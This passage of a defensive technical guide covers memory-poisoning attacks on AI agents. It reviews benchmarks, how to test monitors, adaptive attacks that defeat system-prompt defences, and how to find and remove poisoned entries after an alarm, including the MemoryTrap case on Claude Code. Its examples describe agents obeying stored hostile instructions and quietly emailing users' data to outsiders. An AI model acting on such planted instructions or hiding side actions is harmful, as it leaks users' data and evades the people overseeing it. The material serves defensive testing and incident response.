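Rates like these are easy to misread if the denominator is unclear. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* in the ICML programme gives the 60% to 89% range as a share of stored entries, but a later version gives it as a share of retrieved entries, which matches the data. The name of a metric can also be misleading. The "retrieval success rate" in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* counts changes in the agent's behaviour, not retrievals.

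Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo, from November 2026, follows entries through 155 sequences of sessions on five memory systems. It separates what the agent does when it first reads the hostile text from what it does later. With Mem0, tuning the text to the memory system reduced immediate compliance from 21% to 10% but raised compliance in later sessions from 8% to 21%. A tester who watched only the first session would have concluded that tuning weakened the attack.

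Their stage rates also show where tuning helped. With Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72% of later sessions, but the agent acted on 64% of those retrievals, up from 24%. A monitor that counted only retrievals would have shown little of this change.

Timing and the choice of model also mattered. When Yang and colleagues planted the tuned text halfway through a sequence instead of at the start, the agent acted on it in 7% of later sessions with Letta, down from 46%, but in 25% with Mem0, up from 21%. When they used text tuned on GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.4-mini, it worked more often with Memora (49%, up from 30%) but almost never with Graphiti (0.3%, down from 9%). An operator should therefore plant entries at several points and repeat the test after changing the model.

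*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in the Findings of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), uses "stage" differently, to mean the part of the agent the attacker corrupts: planning, memory or tools. It tests seven existing attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive a simulated car. Across the question, code and driving tasks, attacks on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini succeeded on average 44% of the time through planning, 78% through memory and 60% through tools.

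The 78% figure matches the average result when a fifth of the memory was poisoned. When a tenth was poisoned, the average was 53%. The individual results behind the 78% range from 31% to 98%, depending on the attack, task and model. The attacks start with poisoned material already in memory, so they do not test whether an agent would have stored it.

Feng and colleagues tried one detection method. They compared word probabilities in the agents' outputs, because some backdoors in standalone models make the attacker's chosen words unusually probable. The differences were small and inconsistent even when the attacks worked.

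| Benchmark | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Undisclosed | Detection tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Memory* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Hostile documents only |
| MemoryDojo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| *BackdoorAgent* | No | No | Yes | No | Word probabilities |
| *Injection-Execution Dissociation* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Filters on messages and documents |

An operator can use these benchmarks to decide which attacks to try and to see which stages are likely to be weak. None of them measures how often the user would have noticed the side action or a monitor would have caught it in progress. Lee and colleagues measured disclosure, but in sessions without memory.

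Results from someone else's setup may not apply to yours. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 stored nearly every entry when the software presented documents and memory tools in the style of OpenAI's products, and fewer when it used Anthropic's or Google's style.

### Zeros that come from the test itself

An attack can fail because of a mistake in the test. Leong's first trial of 21 models found no data theft in 210 runs because the document collection was empty and the agents never encountered the attack. With the hostile document in place, three Gemini models that had looked resistant sent data to the attacker in 1, 5 and 10 out of 10 runs each.

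Later, a software error made the memory tool store a label instead of the attacker's instruction. GPT-5.1 sent data to the attacker in none of 10 runs with the error and in all 10 without it. Checking the memory after the first session would have exposed the error.

The task produced a third set of zeros. Leong first asked the agents to draft an email, then supplied the content in a follow-up and asked them to send it.

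| Model | Thefts when asked for a draft | Thefts when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

The first three models had looked safe because they sent almost no email of any kind. The follow-up changed both the content and the permission to send, so we can't tell which made the difference. Leong also wrote the second request after seeing the zeros. But the result does show that the first task was a poor test of whether these models would act on a stored instruction.

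Some trials should therefore ask the email assistant to send something about tax, such as a summary for the accountant. The first three models always included the legitimate recipient and added the attacker. A monitor that only checks whether the user asked for an email would pass such a message, so the monitor has to check every address.

Before trusting a count of zero side actions, the tester should run a positive control, a trial in which the side action is known to occur. If the marker email doesn't appear in that trial, the test is faulty.

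### How to read a clean result

Suppose the assistant sends the marker email in 60 independent trials and the monitoring detects every one. The arithmetic is the same as for ordinary tests that never meet a rare trigger. After $n$ trials without a miss, the highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Side actions, all detected | Miss rate still possible |
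|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

This limit is one-sided, whereas the formula used earlier for Leong's tests of read-then-send patterns gives the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is 6% for 60 trials. If the monitoring misses one of the 60, the one-sided limit rises to about 8%.

A trial counts here only if the assistant carries out the side action, because otherwise the action monitor has nothing to detect. At the invented success rate of 12%, getting 60 side actions takes about 500 attempts. Writing the entry straight into memory reduces this to about 300, and putting it directly into the model's input reduces it to about 150. These shortcuts skip the earlier checks, so the operator still needs some complete runs to test those checks.

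The trials must also be independent. If the tester runs each of six attacks ten times and every repetition gives the same result as the first, the test has only six independent trials, and the miss rate could be as high as 39% rather than 5%. Leong makes the same point about the judges that flagged one document 50 times, and about the 5,040 runs on open models, where most groups of 40 runs ended identically.

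The limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. A test of sixty thefts by email provides no evidence about thefts through an image or a calendar invitation. An average across kinds can mislead because attackers do not choose among them at random. If the monitoring always catches five kinds of attack and never catches a sixth, its average miss rate is 17%, but an attacker who uses the sixth will succeed every time. The operator should therefore calculate a separate limit for each kind.

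### Attacks that adapt to the monitoring

A fixed set of attacks usually makes a defence look better than it is, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails. *Hidden in Memory* tested a defence that added rules to the system prompt to stop the agent saving memories from outside documents, and refined the rules with an automatic search. For false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, the original attack succeeded against this defence in 6% of attempts on Kimi-K2.6, and an attack adapted to the new prompt succeeded in 65%. On GPT-5.5 the rate rose from 1% to 15%, while on Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it stayed at zero.

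An operator can imitate this on the isolated copy by having someone who knows how the monitoring works revise the attacks it caught in the first round and try again. Revised attacks are sometimes less effective than the originals, so the operator should report whichever result is worse for the monitoring. The people who tune the monitoring should not see the final set of attacks, or they may tune it to recognise only those.

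### Conditions for accepting a monitoring system

An operator can reasonably accept the monitoring if it meets these conditions:

- The tested copy matches the live agent, and the side action occurs in a positive control.
- The records show, for every trial, whether the agent stored the entry, received it, acted on it and disclosed the action, and which monitor raised an alarm.
- For each important kind of attack, the monitoring detects at least 60 independent side actions without a miss, or enough to meet a stricter limit set in advance.
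- The result includes attacks revised by someone who knows the monitoring.
- Alarms that are meant to prevent harm come before the action takes effect.
- Several thousand harmless sessions, including legitimate emails to new addresses, produce no more false alarms than the staff can review.
- A monitor that crashes or times out raises an alarm or holds the action. One of Leong's judges let documents through when it failed.
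- The operator repeats the test after any change to the model, memory software, tools, system prompt or monitoring.

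## Finding and removing the poisoned entry after an alarm

Suppose a monitor flags session S-946, in which the invented assistant answered a tax question and also emailed the user's message to an outsider. The operator has to prevent further thefts, find the memory entry that caused this one, and remove that entry and anything derived from it. The order of these steps matters because an agent that keeps running can overwrite the evidence or save new copies of the hostile text.

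1. Stop the agent's outgoing actions and its writes to memory.
2. Copy the memory store and the logs.
3. List the entries that the software put into the model's input in the flagged session.
4. Replay the session without those entries to see which of them cause the side action.
5. Trace the responsible entry back to its source and forward to everything derived from it.
6. Remove all of these from the agent's reach.
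7. Replay the session again to check that the side action has stopped.
8. Find every earlier session that retrieved any of these entries, and check what the agent did there.

### Stopping the agent and preserving the evidence

Matsuoka recommends first revoking the agent's credentials, blocking outside connections, switching off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These measures work even when nobody yet knows the trigger or the location of the hostile text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds freezing the queues of pending work, which for the assistant would include emails waiting to be sent. If users can't do without the assistant, the operator can let it keep answering questions with its memory and all outgoing tools switched off.

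The operator should also end every open session. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting a record from memory did not stop a running session from leaking the record's content. The leak rate stayed at 86% to 100% because the text survived in material the session had already derived from it.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting incidents with agents, calls for a full record of any memory that the agent can write to. That memory may be in several places. For OpenClaw, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists a database, a curated memory file, daily logs and a user profile. The operator should copy each of these and compute a fingerprint of each copy, so that anyone can later confirm that the copy hasn't changed.

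Investigators should run the replays soon after the alarm. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns that a provider may update or retire a hosted model between the incident and the investigation. Even an unchanged model may not repeat its behaviour, so a single replay is weak evidence.

### Scoring an entry by leaving it out

The event record for S-946 lists three retrieved entries: M-102, M-377 and M-418. If the software hadn't logged them, the operator could rerun the search on the preserved store, but might get different entries if the memory had changed since the theft.

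The first replay should use simulated tools and no memory. If the assistant still sends the email, the cause is outside the memory, such as in the model's weights. Skipping this check can lead an operator to repair the wrong component. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, applied an existing set of methods for explaining agent failures to 64 failures that a poisoned document had caused. One method attributed every failure to the model, another attributed half of them to it, and a third was inconclusive every time.

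If the email stops without memory, the operator can test individual entries. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, describe a method that combines two scores. The influence score measures how much less harmful the agent's behaviour becomes without entry $m$:

$$I(m)=h(q,y)-h\big(q,\ f(q,\,R(q,\,M\setminus\{m\}))\big)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $y$ is the observed harmful output, $M\setminus\{m\}$ is the memory without entry $m$, $R$ is the search that retrieves entries, and $f$ is the agent. The function $h$ scores harm. For the tax theft, $h$ could be 1 if the assistant emails the outsider and 0 if it doesn't. An entry then scores 1 if removing it stops the email. If the operator has several flagged sessions, MemAudit adds up each entry's scores across them and deletes nothing until scoring is finished, so an early deletion can't distort later results.

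The other score measures how badly an entry fits with its neighbours $N(m)$, the entries closest to it in meaning:

$$A(m)=\sum_{k\in N(m)} w(m,k)\,\text{sim}(m,k)$$

The similarity $\text{sim}(m,k)$ is high when two entries concern the same thing, and the weight $w(m,k)$ is high when a small language model judges that they contradict each other. An entry that contradicts others on the same subject therefore gets a high score. MemAudit puts both scores on a common scale and ranks entries by a weighted average:

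$$D(m)=0.6\,\tilde I(m)+0.4\,\tilde A(m)$$

### A worked example

In this invented example, the operator replays S-946 ten times with the full memory, and the assistant emails the outsider in nine of the replays. The operator then leaves out each entry in turn. M-102 is a harmless but outdated note that contradicts newer ones, so its oddity score is 1 on the common scale. M-418 contradicts almost nothing and scores 0.2.

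The last two columns of the table show the same case, except that M-377 now contains a copy of the hostile instruction, and either entry alone is enough to cause the theft.

| Left out of the replay | Emails, only M-418 poisoned | Combined score | Emails, M-377 and M-418 poisoned | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 10 | | 9 of 10 | |
| M-102 | 9 of 10 | 0.40 | 9 of 10 | 0.40 |
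| M-377 | 9 of 10 | 0.00 | 9 of 10 | 0.08 |
| M-418 | 0 of 10 | 0.68 | 9 of 10 | 0.08 |
| M-377 and M-418 | 0 of 10 | | 0 of 10 | |

With one poisoned entry, the test works. The email disappears only when M-418 is removed, so M-418 ranks first. With two poisoned entries, every influence score is zero because the test misses duplicates, as DriftGuard's replays do. The ranking then depends entirely on oddity, and an operator who followed it would delete the harmless M-102 first.

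Testing every pair would solve this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight retrieved entries form 28 pairs and 255 combinations in total. A check that needs fewer replays starts from an empty memory and adds back a single entry each time. The email would reappear with M-377 or M-418 alone, but not with M-102. This check fails if the theft needs two entries together, but leaving out one entry at a time catches it. Running both tests on eight entries takes 16 conditions, plus the replays with full memory and with none. Both tests can still miss more complicated combinations.

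MemAudit's formula compares the observed theft with a replay that lacks one entry, but a single replay can be misleading. If the backdoor works only 40% of the time, a replay without a harmless entry will show no theft 60% of the time, and that entry will look responsible. The operator should therefore run repeated replays with the full memory and without the entry, and compare how often the theft occurs. If it occurs in 40% of replays with the full memory, six replays without the entry that all show no theft are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If it occurs in 6.67%, 44 are needed.

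Ahad and colleagues removed memory entries one at a time, starting with those retrieved most often, and took a majority vote over repeated replays. They found the responsible entry in 21 of 24 attacks and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. But a majority vote over three replays would miss a backdoor that fires 40% of the time in about two out of three cases.

### How well MemAudit worked

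Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit in two tests against MINJA, the attack that plants records through ordinary queries. In the question-answering test, poisoned records made up 20% of the memory, and the attack made the agent give wrong answers to questions containing the trigger. In the shopping test, poisoned records made up 15% of the memory. The agent shopped on a simulated website in up to 15 steps, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought the attacker's product. The table shows attack success before and after MemAudit removed the highest-ranked entries.

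| Task and model | Before | Influence score only | Oddity score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 48% | 47% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 46% | 50% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of entries at random left attack success between 49% and 87%, so the ranking clearly helped. The exact results are less certain, because another table in the paper gives 0% instead of 10% for DeepSeek on questions. The zeros also depend on the weight of 0.6. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, attack success stayed between 19% and 40%, and an operator can't know in advance which weight suits their agent.

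MemAudit stopped working when poisoned entries were common. Attack success after the clean-up was 40% to 70% with 25% of the question-answering memory poisoned, and 80% to 87% with 24% of the shopping memory poisoned. Tan and colleagues explain that the poisoned entries then support each other, so removing one has little effect, and they no longer contradict their neighbours. This is the two-entry problem on a larger scale. The researchers suggest restoring an earlier memory or cleaning the whole store in such cases.

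An adapted version did worse in a later test. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran it on 150 cases with GPT-4o, and it removed only 31% of the faulty entries. Most of the cases involved honest mistakes, such as outdated notes, rather than attacks, so the result is better evidence about general repair than about finding a backdoor.

### Why somebody must notice the theft first

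MemAudit needs a harmful event to replay. Without one, $h$ is zero from the start, and no entry can get a positive influence score. When the attack works through a covert side action, the defender has no known event to replay. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help with failures that nobody detects. The oddity score doesn't need an event, but by itself it left a third to a half of the attacks working. DriftGuard avoids the problem by predicting an entry's effect before the agent acts.

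The investigator must also know what to look for in the replays. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the harm score checked directly for the attacker's goal, such as the purchase of a particular product. An operator who has found the outsider's address in the tool-call log can write an equally exact check, but a vague complaint alone doesn't give enough detail to write one.

The alarm therefore has to come from monitoring, but the monitoring doesn't have to catch every theft, because one alarm is enough to begin tracing the others. If a monitor had an independent 30% chance of catching each of the five monthly thefts, it would raise at least one alarm in 83% of months.

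### Copies and summaries

According to the write record, M-418 came from email E-77. The operator should move E-77 out of the mailbox the assistant can read. Otherwise, the assistant could open the email and save the instruction again.

Tracing forward is harder. If the assistant saved a new entry while M-418 was in its input, that entry may repeat the instruction. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can bring the contamination back after a clean-up that seemed to work.

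In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) stored invented secrets in agents' memory, built a summary of that memory, and deleted the original records. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the secret in reply to a single question in about two thirds of cases. Agents that had never received the secret never gave it. In another test, only the secret's separate parts and a public rule for joining them remained. Three small models rebuilt the secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

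When Saleh and colleagues removed every summary that drew on the deleted record, or rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records, the models never recovered the secret. The test fully tracked which sources each summary used, which few live systems do. The summaries also copied the text word for word, and the secrets were codes, not instructions to act. The experiment therefore shows how deletion can fail, but it doesn't measure how often a poisoned instruction survives in a real summary.

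When entries lack complete provenance, the operator can search the store for the outsider's address and for entries close in meaning to M-418, then test the results by replay. Some of these entries will mix hostile and useful text. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, planted 30 hostile entries of five kinds in a memory and compared seven ways to remove them. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. But no automatic method that kept the rest of the memory could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source. The proposed format sets such entries aside for a person to review.

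Setting an entry aside must stop the software from retrieving it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines memory systems in which an entry can keep its influence after someone revokes it. An operator can check for this by repeating the search that originally returned the entry.

### MemoryTrap and places outside the memory store

Hostile text can also spread to parts of the system that nobody thinks of as memory. Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attack is now known as MemoryTrap, the name used in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

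A user asked Claude Code to set up an untrusted code repository, and the agent offered to install the packages the repository needed. Once the user approved, an installation script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. The script also changed a global setting to insert attacker-controlled text into the model's input before every prompt, and edited the command-line configuration to turn automatic memory back on at each launch. When the researchers then asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended the shared source code and gave no warning.

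Deleting the memory of only the project where the bad advice appeared would have left the attack running. The other projects' files, the global setting and the command-line configuration also had to be repaired. A clean-up should cover everything that can put text into the model's input, and the operator should rebuild those parts from a protected copy.

Cisco showed the attack persisting across projects, sessions and restarts on one machine. In an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler warns that a poisoned memory could also reach another user's conversation or a subagent, a helper agent that does part of the main agent's work. Cisco's report demonstrates neither, but both are plausible wherever users or agents share memory. In such a system, the operator has to trace the poisoned entry across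 user accounts and into each subagent's memory store.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which took away the poisoned files' special authority. According to Cisco, Anthropic also holds that scripts running as the user may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Operators therefore can't rely on the product to prevent every such change.

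### Removing entries or restoring an earlier store

The operator can remove the poisoned entries individually or replace the whole memory with a backup made before 3 March, when the assistant opened E-77. Removing entries individually keeps more of the useful information but leaves behind any poisoned entries that the tracing missed. Restoring a backup doesn't require anyone to find every poisoned entry, but it also discards legitimate ones. If the assistant saves 1,000 entries a month, restoring a 2 March backup on 14 April would lose about 1,400 entries. It would also bring back notes that users had since corrected or asked the assistant to forget. Restoring only helps if the operator has dated the first poisoning correctly.

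The agent shouldn't do the removal itself. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents repair their own poisoned memory in 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system. On average, the agents removed the hostile content in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% did they do so while keeping every required harmless entry. Results for one memory system, A-MEM, ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the agent and model. Software that removes entries by identifier gives the operator more control.

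Wang and colleagues compared several repairs on their 150 cases. They told each method which entries were faulty, although the MemAudit version ran its own audit. A case counted as corrected if the agent then gave the right answer to the request that had failed. They also reran corrected cases from the repaired memory to see whether the failure returned.

| Repair | Cases corrected | Failure returned, if corrected | Harmless entries kept | Model calls |
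|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every retrieved entry | 34% | 43% | 79% | 4 |
| Empty the memory | 41% | 20% | 0% | 4 |
| MemAudit version | 32% | 29% | 98% | 10 |
| Language model plans the repair | 77% | 12% | 100% | 10 |
| Trace dependencies, replay affected steps | 85% | 27% | 100% | 6 |
| Trace dependencies, replay nearly all steps | 84% | 7% | 100% | 24 |

Replaying more of the session took about four times as many model calls but made the failure much less likely to return. After a theft, that is usually worth the extra calls. An operator should also be stricter than this method about derived entries. The method keeps a derived entry if any unaffected source supports it, so it could keep a summary of twelve emails even if one was hostile. It is safer to set such a summary aside and rebuild it from the other eleven.

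One approach is to restore an earlier copy of the memory and then redo the later writes without the hostile material. *Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar) compares this with a narrower repair that removes only the affected entries and redoes only the writes they influenced. In scripted tests with a searchable memory, both stopped the attack and preserved 75% of the useful information that later tasks needed, but the narrower repair took 9 extra model calls instead of 17. With rolling summaries, each built on the last, the narrower repair was never safe, and the software had to fall back on the earlier copy every time. In a live check with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack was stopped in all six runs, but these covered only two tasks. Uyar also assumed that the operator already knew the hostile source.

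For the email assistant, removal is better if the event record is complete and the replays point to one or two entries. If there are many poisoned entries, or the software recorded no sources, the operator should restore the earlier copy and add back only entries that users wrote themselves. It is hard to estimate from existing research how often either method will work. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none of the works it examined reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

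### Checking the repair and the earlier sessions

After the removal, the operator replays S-946 from the repaired store and lets the software search again, because deleting M-418 frees a place in the results that a copy ranked just below it can fill. In *MemPoison*, deleting the known poisoned entry and searching again restored clean behaviour in more than 90% of cases at difficulty levels 1 to 3. The operator should also try differently worded tax questions, since each may retrieve other entries.

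The operator then uses the retrieval log to find which earlier sessions received M-418 or anything derived from it. At five tax sessions a month, about seven took place in the 42 days between the planting and the alarm. The operator reads the tool calls in each one, including calls to addresses other than the outsider's. If the memory is an explicit list, every session since 3 March received the entry, so starting with the outgoing actions is quicker.

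Repairing the memory does not undo the emails already sent, so the operator also has to tell the affected users what the outsider received, change any passwords or keys it contained, and notify regulators where the law requires it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that operators who claim recovery list the derived items they repaired and tested, and those that remain out of reach. For the assistant, the items out of reach might include a summary that a user exported or a note that another company's agent copied. The operator can restore outgoing email once the replays are clean, and should watch for the outsider's address and for any tax session that sends anything.
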